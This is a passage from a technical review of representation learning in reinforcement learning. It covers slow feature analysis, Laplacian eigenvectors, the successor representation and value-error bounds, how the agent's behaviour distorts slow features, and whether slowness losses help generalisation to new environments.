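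The eigenvalues are $1 - \cos(\pi k/5)$ for $k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4$, and with unit variance the features for $k \geq 1$ are $\sqrt{2}\cos(\pi k(i - \tfrac{1}{2})/5)$ in cell *i*:

| Shape along the corridor | λ | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half a wave | 0.19 | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.83 | −1.34 |
| One wave | 0.69 | 1.14 | −0.44 | −1.41 | −0.44 | 1.14 |
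| One and a half waves | 1.31 | 0.83 | −1.34 | 0 | 1.34 | −0.83 |
| Two waves | 1.81 | 0.44 | −1.14 | 1.41 | −1.14 | 0.44 |

The half wave falls steadily from the left wall to the right wall, so it gives the agent's position along the corridor. The full wave is high at both ends and lowest in the middle, so it separates the middle from the ends but not the two ends from each other. The last two features zigzag, and the two-wave feature changes sign with every step.

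These are the shapes Wiskott found for the slowest possible signals, except that the waves span the corridor instead of the duration of the recording. As a check, the half wave is 0.83 at cell 2 and averages 0.67 over the two neighbouring cells. The difference is 0.16, which is 0.19 times 0.83.

The same pattern appears in two dimensions. Seabrook and Wiskott simulated a million steps of a random walk in an open room of 15 by 10 cells and applied a version of SFA to the recording. The features were cosine waves along one wall, along the other, or products of the two. The slowest feature had a correlation of 0.99 between successive steps, and the fastest had −0.6. Features of intermediate speed have nearly equal eigenvalues, so they are the first to mix when the recording is short.

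An agent with a camera receives images rather than the number of its cell. The slowest features of the images are the same as those of the cell numbers if every state produces a different image and the encoder can compute any function of the image. Both assumptions can fail in practice, since two corridors may look alike and a small network can't represent every function.

### The successor representation

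Peter Dayan's *successor representation* of 1993 starts from prediction instead of slowness. It describes a state by how often the agent can expect to visit each state from there, and later visits count for less:

$$M(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+k} = s')\;\middle|\;s_t = s\right], \qquad M = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k P^k = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the agent is in $s'$ and 0 otherwise. In the corridor with γ = 0.95, the successor representation of the left-hand cell is (6.1, 4.6, 3.6, 3.0, 2.7). The agent starts in that cell and often bumps into the wall beside it, so that cell has the most expected visits.

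Multiplying expected visits by rewards gives the value function, $v = Mr$. If the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends in the right-hand cell and no reward elsewhere, the values of the cells from left to right are 2.7, 3.0, 3.6, 4.6 and 6.1.

Seabrook and Wiskott derived an exact relation between this matrix and SFA. It requires a finite number of states, an infinitely long recording, and an input that has one entry per state, equal to 1 for the current state and 0 for the others. The walk must also be *ergodic*, which means that the agent keeps coming back to every state and doesn't do so in a fixed rhythm. Plain SFA then solves the eigenvector problem of the Laplacian. To get the successor representation, one has to change SFA's objective so that it maximises a sum of correlations over all time lags, with weight $\gamma^k$ on lag *k*. The solutions are the eigenvectors of

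$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M + M_{\text{rev}})$$

where $M_{\text{rev}}$ is the successor representation of the same walk with time running backwards. SFA needs this averaging because a correlation between two frames is the same in either direction of time.

A recording of a *reversible* walk has the same statistics when played backwards, so $M_{\text{rev}} = M$. The corridor walk is reversible. For reversible walks, plain SFA, the multi-lag version and the successor representation have the same eigenvectors. An eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue λ has eigenvalue $1/(1 - \gamma(1-\lambda))$ in $M$, which gives 20, 4.3, 1.4, 0.77 and 0.57 for the corridor. The slowest features have the largest eigenvalues in $M$, so they contribute most to long-run predictions.

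Most real behaviour has a preferred direction, so it isn't reversible. Plain SFA and the multi-lag version can then produce different features, and $M$ may have complex eigenvectors. Slow features are exactly the eigenvectors of the successor representation for random walks in simple mazes, but only approximately so for an agent that heads for a goal.

### Why values change slowly

The *Bellman equation* states that the value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

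$$v(s_t) = r_t + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})]$$

Rearranged, it gives the expected change over one step:

$$\mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})] - v(s_t) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,v(s_t) - r_t}{\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.95 and no reward at the current step, the value rises by about 5% on average. A single step can change it by more. For example, from the fourth cell of the corridor, which has a value of 4.6, the agent moves to a cell worth either 6.1 or 3.6.

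The *average-reward* setting has no discount factor and makes it possible to measure this smoothness exactly. The value of a state is then the total extra reward that the agent can expect from starting there, compared with its long-run average. Let $\bar r$ be the reward minus that average. The Bellman equation becomes $v(s_t) = \bar r(s_t) + \mathbb{E}[v(s_{t+1})]$, and combining it with the Laplacian identity gives

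$$\left\langle (v(s_{t+1}) - v(s_t))^2\right\rangle = 2\,\langle v \cdot \bar r\rangle$$

The average squared change in value is twice the covariance between value and reward. When the right-hand cell gives a reward of 1, the values in the corridor are −1.6, −1.2, −0.4, 0.8 and 2.4. Their variance is 2.11 and their average squared change is 0.96, so scaling the values to unit variance gives a Δ of 0.45. The slowest possible feature in this corridor has a Δ of 0.38 and the fastest 3.62, so this value function is almost as slow as possible, even though only one cell gives a reward.

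The reward is much less smooth than the value function. Both are sums of the corridor's wave patterns, but in the value function each of the reward's patterns is divided by its eigenvalue. This multiplies the half wave by 5.2 and the two-wave pattern by only 0.55. Adding up rewards over a long random walk averages out the fast patterns and preserves the slow ones.

This no longer helps if the reward contains hardly any slow pattern. Suppose the rewards in the cells alternate between 1 and −1, starting and ending with 1. The values are then 0.8, −0.8, 0, −0.8 and 0.8. Their Δ is 2.5, which makes them faster than pure noise, whose Δ is 2. The constant and the half wave capture none of this function.

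Irreversible transitions cause a different problem. A robot at the top of a staircase may be one action away from falling to a state with a far lower value. If it rarely falls, the fall adds little to the average squared change in the features, so a slow representation can place the two states close together, even though the robot needs to tell them apart to avoid falling.

### How large can the error be?

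Suppose an agent keeps only the *k* slowest features and estimates values as a weighted sum of them. Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, proved an upper bound on the error in the average-reward setting. It holds for any fixed policy under which the walk is ergodic, including policies whose walks aren't reversible:

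$$\|v - \hat v_k\| \;\leq\; \frac{\|\bar r\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_2\lambda_{k+1}}} \;+\; \|v\|\sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\lambda_{k+1} - \lambda_k}}$$

The norm $\|f\|$ is $\sqrt{\langle f^2\rangle}$, so errors count more in states that the agent visits often. The eigenvalues are in increasing order, starting from $\lambda_1 = 0$, and *k* includes the constant feature. The first term is the *truncation error*, which comes from leaving out the faster features. It depends on $\lambda_2$, the *spectral gap*, and on $\lambda_{k+1}$, the eigenvalue of the first omitted feature. The second term comes from errors in the learned features.

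The proof of the first term has two steps. Every omitted pattern adds at least $\lambda_{k+1}$ times its squared size to the quadratic form $\langle v \cdot Lv\rangle$, so a smooth value function can't contain much of the omitted patterns:

$$\|v - v_k\|^2 \leq \frac{\langle v \cdot Lv\rangle}{\lambda_{k+1}}$$

The Bellman equation then limits how rough the value function can be, because $\langle v \cdot Lv\rangle = \langle v \cdot \bar r\rangle \leq \|\bar r\|^2/\lambda_2$. Putting the second inequality into the first and taking the square root gives the bound.

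For two features in the corridor, the first step of the calculation gives $1/\sqrt{0.191 \times 0.691} = 2.75$. The table below gives errors as multiples of the reward norm $\|\bar r\|$. The last column is the actual error when the reward is in the right-hand cell.

| Features kept, including the constant | Bound | Largest error any reward can cause | Error with the reward in the last cell |
|---|---|---|---|
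| 2 | 2.75 | 1.45 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

The value function has a norm of 3.6 on this scale, so a guarantee of 2.75 is rather weak. The features do much better than this. The constant and the half wave capture 94% of the variance in value, and adding the full wave raises this to 99%.

The bound is loose because its two steps cannot both be tight. The first is tight if all the roughness of the value function lies in the omitted patterns, and the second is tight if the reward has the shape of the slowest pattern. In a reversible walk, the largest possible error is $\|\bar r\|/\lambda_{k+1}$, which gives the third column. This error does not depend on the spectral gap as long as the agent keeps the corresponding feature.

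*The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) gives a simpler bound for discounted rewards. If the first *k* eigenvectors reproduce the reward function with some error, the resulting error in the value function is at most 1/(1 − γ) times that error, or 20 times when γ = 0.95. This bound is again loose for the corridor. If the agent keeps the constant and the half wave, the value error is at most 1.4 times the remaining reward error, because the factor of 20 applies to errors in the constant pattern, which the agent has kept.

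Both bounds concern values that are weighted sums of features. A neural network that takes the features as input can also combine them nonlinearly. In the corridor, the half wave has a different value in every cell, so a flexible enough network could compute any value function from that one feature. But it would need more data to learn the function than a weighted sum of the right features would.

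### Long corridors and narrow doors

In a corridor of *n* cells, the spectral gap is $1 - \cos(\pi/n)$, or about $\pi^2/2n^2$ when *n* is large. With two features, the bound is then about $n^2/\pi^2$ times the reward norm. Lengthening the corridor from five cells to ten raises the bound from 2.75 to 10.3 times the reward norm, and at 50 cells it reaches about 250. Adding features lowers the bound, but in the ten-cell corridor it is still 3.2 with nine of the ten features.

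The real error grows too, though mostly because the values become larger. With the reward in the last cell, the error of the two-feature estimate rises from 0.89 to 2.7 times the reward norm as the corridor grows from five cells to ten. The share of the variance that the two features capture falls only from 94% to 93%.

Bottlenecks have a similar effect on the spectral gap. For example, a robot might move between two rooms of equal size through a narrow door, crossing once every 200 steps on average. A feature that is 1 in one room and −1 in the other has zero mean and unit variance. Its squared change is 4 when the robot crosses and 0 otherwise, so its Δ is 4/200 = 0.02. The slowest feature can't have a larger Δ than this, so $\lambda_2$ is at most 0.01.

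If the next eigenvalue is 0.1, the bound for two features is at least 32 times the reward norm. But the slowest feature is close to a label for the room the robot is in, which is useful when the reward is in one of the rooms. If the walk is reversible, the largest possible error with two features is 10 times the reward norm, however narrow the door is. This error comes from differences within each room, which only the later features describe.

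Giorgi and colleagues tested the role of connectivity in grids of 15 by 15 cells with a goal in one corner. The agent moved at random, gaining 1 for reaching the goal and losing 1 on each step that did not reach it. The researchers added between 1 and 50 walls, always leaving every cell reachable, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. With 20 features, the error increased as they added walls and the spectral gap shrank. This happened with both exact eigenvectors and features learned from data, though the learned features had larger errors. Keeping more exact eigenvectors reduced the error.

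This agrees with the theorem, but it doesn't show that the spectral gap was responsible. Closing a passage also tends to lower the other eigenvalues, including that of the first omitted feature. It also makes the goal harder to reach by chance, which can increase the differences in value between cells. This can increase the error too, because the researchers measured absolute error rather than error relative to the size of the values.

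### When the learned features are not exact

The second term in the bound depends on ε, the amount by which the sum of the learned features' quadratic forms exceeds the smallest possible sum. For two features in the corridor, $\lambda_3 - \lambda_2$ is 0.5. If ε is 0.01, the term is $\sqrt{0.02/0.5} = 0.2$ times the norm of the value function, so a small shortfall in training can have a noticeable effect.

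The term grows without limit as the gap between the eigenvalues of the last feature kept and the first one omitted shrinks to zero. In a square room, half a wave from left to right is exactly as slow as half a wave from front to back. An agent that keeps only the constant and one other feature may learn either wave or any mixture of the two, because the loss is the same for all of them. If the reward is against the left-hand wall, the front-to-back wave is useless. Keeping both waves avoids the problem, so *k* is better chosen where there is a clear jump between eigenvalues.

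### Learning the features with a neural network

Sridhar Mahadevan introduced these features to reinforcement learning in 2005 under the name *proto-value functions*. The agent explored, built the graph from its transitions and computed the eigenvectors of the Laplacian. It then combined these eigenvectors to approximate value functions, which sped up learning. Like Böhmer's filters, the features could serve several tasks in the same environment.

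Computing the eigenvectors directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, according to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026). It also gives features only for the states included in the computation. Marlos Machado and colleagues later used smaller matrices, built from observed transitions or learned successor representations, but still had to decompose them.

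Wu and colleagues removed both limitations by training a neural network with a *graph drawing objective*. The name comes from a technique for drawing graphs so that connected nodes appear close together. For *d* features, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{d}(f_k(s_t) - f_k(s_{t+1}))^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j,k}\big(f_j(u)f_k(u) - \delta_{jk}\big)\big(f_j(v)f_k(v) - \delta_{jk}\big)\right]$$

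The first term is half the slowness penalty. In the second, *u* and *v* are two states drawn independently, and $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. On average, this term equals the squared violation of SFA's unit-variance and decorrelation constraints, without the zero-mean condition, so one feature can be constant. Using two independent states avoids the upward bias that comes from squaring an estimate from a single mini-batch.

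The second term also has a geometric meaning. If $z_u$ and $z_v$ are the two representations, the sum inside it equals

$$(z_u^\top z_v)^2 - \|z_u\|^2 - \|z_v\|^2 + d$$

Minimising the repulsion term pushes the representations of random states towards right angles and stops them from shrinking to zero. The loss therefore pulls neighbours together and pushes random pairs apart, like the contrastive losses in the previous section, but its ideal solution is known.

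The researchers compared this loss with Machado's two methods in a four-room grid of 152 cells. The network received either the number of the cell, its coordinates or a small image of the whole grid. With all three inputs, this loss came closer to the correct set of features than Machado's methods did. In mazes, two cells on opposite sides of a wall were far apart in the learned features if the way round was long. Agents learned to reach goals faster when their reward included this distance than when it included straight-line distance.

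However, the loss determines only the space that the *d* features span, not the individual features. In the corridor, the half wave and the full wave have eigenvalues of 0.19 and 0.69. Their sum and their difference, rescaled to unit variance, each have a quadratic form of 0.44. Both pairs total 0.88, so training can end with either. A weighted sum of all the features is unaffected, because both pairs can express the same functions. The choice of pair matters when an agent uses features one at a time, for example to generate exploratory behaviour, or when someone wants to drop the faster ones.

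In *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021), Wang, Zhou and colleagues broke the tie with a *generalised graph drawing objective*, which gives each feature a different weight. With weights of 2 and 1, the objective is 2 × 0.19 + 0.69 = 1.07 for the separate waves and 3 × 0.44 = 1.32 for the mixed pair, so the separate waves now have the lower value. The researchers proved that the correct eigenvectors are the only solution, apart from their signs, if the constraints hold exactly and no two eigenvalues are equal.

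Learned features were compared with the true ones in two grid environments and two continuous ones, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Features learned with the original loss scored between 0.22 and 0.31, and those learned with the new loss scored between 0.78 and 0.99. The score of 0.78 came from a continuous maze.

However, networks are trained with penalties, which don't enforce the constraints exactly. *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning* (Gomez, Bowling and Machado, 2023) showed that gradient descent on the penalised version can still settle on mixed features. A penalty also shrinks the features, the fastest ones most, as with the variance penalties in the previous section. The best penalty weight varied between environments, and the only way to find it was to compare the learned features with the true eigenvectors, which defeats the purpose of learning them. The loss also didn't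 provide accurate eigenvalues.

Their *augmented Lagrangian Laplacian objective*, or ALLO, makes two changes:

$$\max_{\beta}\min_{f}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}\langle f_i \cdot Lf_i\rangle + \sum_{k\leq j}\beta_{jk}\,c_{jk} + b\sum_{k\leq j}c_{jk}^2, \qquad c_{jk} = \langle f_j \cdot \mathrm{sg}(f_k)\rangle - \delta_{jk}$$

The stop-gradient operator, sg, treats its input as fixed when the program computes gradients. Training therefore adjusts each feature to the ones before it but not to the ones after it. The first feature is learned as if it were the only one, the second becomes the slowest pattern uncorrelated with the first, and so on. This restores the ordering that SFA had from the start.

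The second change is that the program adjusts the numbers $\beta_{jk}$ along with the network. Each keeps changing while its constraint $c_{jk}$ isn't zero, so the constraints can hold exactly without a very large penalty weight *b*. At the solution, $\beta_{jj}$ equals $-2\lambda_j$, the negative of the feature's Δ, so the method also yields the eigenvalues. Gomez and colleagues proved that the correctly ordered eigenvectors are the only stable outcome for any *b* above 2, again if no eigenvalue occurs twice.

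They then fixed the settings and trained on 12 grid environments, with 60 random seeds each. The generalised objective failed completely in the two smallest mazes and partly in the two largest environments. ALLO came close to the true eigenvectors in every environment except GridRoomSym-4, whose symmetry probably produces the repeated eigenvalues that the proof excludes. ALLO's advantage was statistically significant in nine environments. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that the stop-gradient operator and raising *b* during training were both important for accuracy. The $\beta_{jk}$ made little difference to the eigenvectors and served mainly to recover the eigenvalues.

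The plain distance between two states' features can be a poor measure of how hard it is to get from one state to the other. In 2022, Kaixin Wang and colleagues proposed correcting this by rescaling each feature according to its eigenvalue.

ALLO is still used. *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) describes it as needing little tuning, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* uses its features in a planner. Other researchers have extended the approach to agents that keep learning features as they act. *DROGO* (2026) adapts graph drawing to the default representation, which is related to the successor representation and accounts for rewards along the way.

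## How does the agent's own behaviour change which features are slow?

A slowness loss averages over the transitions the agent experiences, so the features depend on the policy as well as the environment. A robot that wanders through a maze at random learns different features than one that heads for a goal in the same maze.

In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) fed the simulated view of a moving animal into stacked SFA modules, followed by a step that made the outputs sparse. The outputs responded to the animal's location, its head direction or the spot it was looking at, depending only on how it moved. Part of the reason is that the animal's movement affects how fast each of these quantities changes. If it walks slowly but often turns its head, its position changes more slowly than its head direction.

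The policy also determines how much each place counts in the average, and this can distort the features even when there is only one quantity to represent.

### A corridor with a goal at one end

Suppose the five-cell corridor from the previous section has a goal at its right end, and the agent now steps right with probability 2/3 and left with probability 1/3. In the long run, it visits each cell twice as often as the cell to its left.

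| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of visits, random walk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share of visits, goal-seeking | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Slowest feature, random walk | 1.34 | 0.83 | 0 | −0.83 | −1.34 |
| Slowest feature, goal-seeking | 3.47 | 2.23 | 0.82 | −0.18 | −0.61 |

The random walker's feature differs by 0.51 between the first two cells and by the same amount between the last two. The goal-seeker's feature differs by 1.23 between the first two cells but by only 0.44 between the two nearest the goal.

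The unit-variance constraint explains much of this. If the agent spends a fraction $\rho(s)$ of its time in state $s$, a feature $f$ must satisfy

$$\sum_s \rho(s) f(s)^2 = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad |f(s)| \leq \frac{1}{\sqrt{\rho(s)}}$$

A feature can take large values in rarely visited states without adding much to its variance. It can also change quickly there without becoming much less slow on average, because the agent seldom makes those transitions. The biased walk is still reversible, since in the long run the agent crosses each boundary between cells equally often in both directions. The distortion is therefore separate from the problems with irreversible behaviour in the previous section.

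### Features from goal-directed behaviour

*Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior* (Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott, 2025) studies how an agent's behaviour affects slow features in an idealised setting. An environment and a fixed policy together form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. For a finite chain in which the agent keeps returning to every state, the researchers could directly calculate the optimal slow features for an infinitely long recording and an encoder that can compute any function.

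The first example was a corridor of 200 states. When the agent stepped left and right equally often, the features were the familiar waves. When it stepped right 48% of the time and left 52%, they became almost flat at the left end and very large at the right. This small bias compounds along the corridor, so the agent visits the leftmost state about eight million times as often as the rightmost. It reaches the rightmost state about once in 108 million steps, so a recording of realistic length would probably not include that end at all.

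The researchers then placed a reward in the corridor and calculated the optimal value function exactly, with γ = 0.95. They used least squares to fit it as a weighted sum of the slowest features, which came from a separate exploratory policy that stepped away from the reward with probability ζ. This policy was goal-directed when ζ was below 0.5, random at 0.5 and goal-averse above 0.5.

Features learned from goal-directed behaviour fit the value function worse than features learned from a random walk. The value function peaks at the reward, but the goal-directed agent spends most of its time there and the features are flattest there, so the fitted curve was too flat. The difference was largest with few features, which is a drawback for a method meant to produce a short representation.

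These results are compatible with the error bound that Giorgi and colleagues proved, because the bound concerns the value function of the policy that generated the features. The bound also weights errors by how often that policy visits each state, which makes sense if the agent learns its value estimates from those visits. An agent's error can be small by this measure even if its features fit the optimal value function poorly.

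### Why avoiding the goal can give better features

Goal-averse behaviour usually gave the best fit. A goal-averse agent rarely visits the reward, so the features are large and steep there, which matches the peak in the value function.

How much this helps depends on the shape of the peak. With γ = 0.95, the optimal value halves about every 14 steps from the reward, which makes a narrow peak in a corridor of 200 states. In the five-cell corridor, the value function is almost a straight line, and features from a random walk fit it best. The constant and the slowest feature together capture 99% of its variance over the cells with a random walk, 98% if the agent steps away from the reward with probability 2/3, and 96% if it steps towards the reward with that probability.

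The main drawback of avoiding the goal is that the agent seldom sees the reward, so it has little data for estimating values near it. The experiments removed this problem by supplying the true value function. An agent would also need to know where the goal is in order to avoid it. The results therefore don't show that agents should avoid their goals while they learn features.

### Three corrections

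Schüler and colleagues tested three ways to undo the distortion, both in the corridor and in a two-dimensional grid.

One option is to change the agent's behaviour. Under a *Boltzmann policy*, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, so the agent strongly favours an action that is much better than the others and chooses almost at random when their values are similar. The values hardly differ far from the reward, so the agent wanders more there and visits states more evenly. The researchers chose β so that, next to the goal, the agent was as likely to choose an optimal action as under the original policy. The Boltzmann policy improved goal-directed features in the corridor but made goal-averse ones slightly worse. In the grid, it clearly helped only when the reward was in a corner, which puts some states very far from it.

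*Learning rate adaptation*, which Franzius and colleagues had introduced for a different purpose, changes the loss instead. It divides each transition's contribution by the probability of that transition:

$$\sum_{s,s'} \rho(s)P(s'|s)\,\frac{1}{P(s'|s)}\,(f(s)-f(s'))^2 = \sum_{s,s'}\rho(s)\,(f(s)-f(s'))^2$$

The second sum runs over transitions that can occur, so a step towards the goal now counts the same as a step away from it. The sum still weights states by $\rho(s)$, so places the agent visits often still dominate. This correction barely changed the features and never gave the best result in either environment.

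The last method, *scale correction*, multiplies each learned feature by $\sqrt{\rho(s)}$ without changing the behaviour or the loss. For the goal-seeker in the five-cell corridor, this gives 1.39, 1.27, 0.66, −0.20 and −0.99, after rescaling so that the squares average 1 over the cells. The value at the far end no longer dwarfs the others, but the feature still crosses zero closer to the goal than the random walker's does. In the 200-state corridor, scale correction always improved goal-directed features and mostly harmed goal-averse ones. In the grid, it made little difference by itself and harmed more often than it helped.

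Combining a Boltzmann policy with scale correction worked best in nearly all the grid settings, and the best behaviour there was then close to a random walk. In the corridor, the combination was the best choice for most goal-directed behaviour, but strongly goal-averse features without any correction did even better.

Scale correction needs an estimate of how often the agent visits each state. The estimate is easy to get in a grid but hard to get with camera images, because the agent may never see exactly the same image twice. The study also used no neural networks, and it's unclear how strongly the distortion affects an encoder that can't represent the optimal features.

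### When the policy keeps improving

So far the policy has been fixed. In deep reinforcement learning it usually improves during training, so the agent visits different states and different features become the slowest. The value estimates that use those features then change too. Because the agent chooses its actions from those estimates, the states it visits change again.

The five-cell corridor shows how a change of features can make a value estimate wrong. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every step in the right-hand cell. It has fitted the optimal value function using a constant feature and the random walker's slowest feature, and its estimate of 16.3 for cell 1 is almost exactly right. If the encoder then switches to the goal-seeker's feature while the value weights stay the same, the estimate drops to 13.6, even though the corridor and the reward are unchanged. Recomputing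 the features from scratch can also flip a feature's sign, because an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is equally slow.

Training for slowness while the policy improves has had disappointing results. According to Schüler and colleagues, Hakenes and Glasmachers (2019) found slow features useful when an agent learned them beforehand, but adding a slowness loss to the reinforcement learning loss made no significant difference at best and harmed performance at worst. Schüler and colleagues add that nobody had published a deeper analysis, partly because researchers didn't understand well enough how slow features from random walks differ from those of directed behaviour. They examined that difference, but without a learning agent, so their study doesn't show what caused the poor results.

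Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, analysed how well value weights can follow a moving target. They assumed that the value estimate is a weighted sum of features, $w^\top\phi$. Let $y$ be the learning target, $\Sigma$ the average of $\phi\phi^\top$, and $b$ the average of $\phi y$. The ideal weights at any moment are $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}b$. If $\Sigma$ stays constant, the error $e = w - w^*$ changes under gradient descent according to

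$$\dot e = -2\Sigma e - \Sigma^{-1}\dot b$$

The first term shrinks the error, and the second comes from the moving target. Both are worst in directions where the features vary little, because $\Sigma$ is small there and $\Sigma^{-1}$ is large. For a given total variance, equal variance in every direction is best.

SFA's constraints ensure that $\Sigma = I$ for the two features, but only on the data used to train the encoder, which here came from the random walker. If the encoder stays fixed while the agent starts to seek the goal, the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ falls from 1 to 0.29, so errors along its eigenvector fade about 3.5 times more slowly.

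Saheb Pasand and colleagues tested the idea by adding the SIGReg loss described earlier to a Q-learning agent. This improved learning in 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 138% in the area under the learning curve. Variance and covariance penalties, which usually accompany a slowness loss, did less well on a smaller set of ten games. This suggests that they help with shifting targets, but less than SIGReg does. None of these agents had a slowness loss, however, so the experiments don't show whether SIGReg would also stabilise slow features.

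### Replay buffers

A replay buffer contains transitions from many past versions of the policy, so a slowness loss on its samples measures slowness under a mixture of old and new behaviour. If half the transitions in the corridor come from the early random walk and half from the goal-seeker, 12% of the samples start in cell 1, compared with 3% for the goal-seeker alone. The mixture makes the visits more even and slows the drift in the features, which can change only as fast as new data replace the old. But some of the old data may be out of date. If someone closes a door in the maze, the loss will keep pulling the features of the two sides together until the old crossings have left the buffer.

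In *Squeezing More from the Stream*, Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026) trained agents without a replay buffer, using each transition once and then discarding it. Their auxiliary loss predicted future representations rather than penalising change, but it faced a similar difficulty, because successive frames are so alike that the encoder can overfit to wherever the agent has just been. This would be especially troublesome for a slowness loss, because the variance constraint would apply only to the last few moments in one corner of the maze.

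The training method used a slowly updated target encoder and removed the part of each auxiliary gradient that pointed in the same direction as a running average of earlier gradients. With these changes, the auxiliary loss made one type of agent learn faster in all the game suites tested and a second type learn faster in most Atari games. A third type needed a further correction to stop the auxiliary gradients from conflicting with those of the reinforcement learning loss.

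### Fixed features and slow updates

Freezing the encoder, as is usual for SFA, stops the features from drifting, but their quality then depends on the initial exploration. Erraqabi and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, point out that learning Laplacian features with a neural network usually presupposes uniform access to all states, which an agent that starts in one corner of a large maze doesn't have. They instead train the encoder together with skills that take the agent to more of the environment, so the data improve as the features do. Sridhar Mahadevan's representation policy iteration (2005) is a compromise that can also update the features later in learning.

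Slow updates let the encoder keep learning but limit how much it changes at a time. A target network, the older copy of the Q-network described earlier, keeps the learning targets steady between updates. When the features change, this copy must include the encoder as well as the layers that estimate values. Otherwise the old value weights would receive new features, as in the corridor example. De Bruin and colleagues address the same mismatch more directly with alternating updates that penalise changes to the Q-values while the encoder learns.

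Ahmed, Bhargav and Ghasemi (2025), in *Online Laplacian-Based Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Laplacian features while the agent's policy was still changing and proved that the procedure converges under mild assumptions. According to the summary in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026), the policy must change by no more than a bounded amount, and accuracy falls if it changes more. Lintunen and Machado's agent also learns such features online. They kept its penalty weight fixed and compressed large outputs because unfamiliar images could otherwise destabilise training.

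A goal that moves during training can cause the same drift, because the agent changes its route even though the maze stays the same. In *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Pham and Dam (2026) studied planning with fixed dynamics and changing rewards. They used the transition graph to decide which values to update first, and built the graph from a softened Boltzmann version of the policy. The softened policy gives every action some probability, so every possible transition stays in the graph when the agent's preferences change. Part of their theory still assumes that the graph stays close to a fixed reference. An encoder could also measure slowness under a softened policy, but it would need a model of the environment or a way to reweight the recorded transitions.

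## Do slowness penalties help agents in environments they were not trained on?

A slowness loss can help an agent in a new environment if it stops the encoder from relying on accidental details of the training environment, but it offers no guarantees. The most direct evidence that it can help comes from a 2018 study of a simulated racing car. Later tests of related losses have had mixed results, and few of them separate the effect of slowness from the losses' other effects.

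### New racetracks

De Bruin and colleagues used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. The car had a forward-facing camera, 19 readings of the distance to the edge of the track, and measurements of its speed and wheel speeds. An encoder combined these inputs into 30 features. Q-learning estimated the values of six combinations of steering and acceleration as weighted sums of those features. The reward rose with speed along the track and fell as the car strayed from the middle.

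With so many inputs and a single number as feedback, an agent can easily learn the wrong cause of a reward. If it gets a low reward in a bend, the cause might be its speed or its distance from the edge, but the reward alone doesn't rule out a tree in the background. If the agent learns to respond to trees, it may do well on one track and fail on the next.

Each agent therefore trained on one of four tracks and then drove on the other three without further training. Two runs per training track gave 8 training runs and 24 test runs. Some agents used Q-learning alone. The others added the slowness and diversity losses described earlier, and losses for reconstructing the inputs, predicting the reward, predicting the next representation (forward dynamics) and identifying the action taken between two representations (inverse dynamics).

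All the agents learned to drive well on the track they were trained on. On the other tracks, agents with auxiliary losses did much better than those without. Plain Q-learning was not the best method in any of the 12 combinations of training and test track. In eight of them, the best method was alternating updates without the term that holds the Q-values steady. Agents with that term came first on all four training tracks, so it seems to have helped on the tracks agents were trained on but made generalisation somewhat worse.

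The researchers then removed losses from the agent with alternating updates to see which ones mattered:

| Losses removed | Performance on the other tracks |
|---|---|
| Slowness and diversity | Much worse |
| Forward and inverse dynamics | Much worse |
| All four of these | As poor as plain Q-learning |
| Reconstruction | Worse early in training, better later |

Without the four temporal losses, the agents still reconstructed their inputs and predicted rewards, but this gave them no advantage on new tracks. Reconstruction probably hurt later in training because it forced the encoder to keep details of the training track that were irrelevant to driving.

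This is good evidence for temporal losses as a group, but weaker evidence for slowness. No agent had slowness as its only auxiliary loss, and the researchers always removed slowness and diversity together. The diversity term also helps to stop the forward dynamics loss from collapsing the representation, so removing the pair may have made the dynamics losses less effective too. The sample is also smaller than it looks, because the 24 test runs come from only eight trained controllers per method.

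The auxiliary losses also slowed learning on the training track. De Bruin and colleagues traced this mainly to the dynamics losses, since agents without them learned about as fast as plain Q-learning. Reusing each experience for more updates did little to speed up learning.

### Recognising consecutive frames

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2022) used the order of frames differently in *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*. In their method, TED, a small classifier predicts from the representations of two frames whether one directly followed the other. The encoder and the classifier train together, alongside the reinforcement learning loss.

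Some of the non-consecutive pairs come from different episodes, and the encoder can recognise these by representing anything that stays fixed during an episode, such as the background colour. Other non-consecutive pairs come from the same episode and have the same background colour, so the encoder also has to represent things that move.

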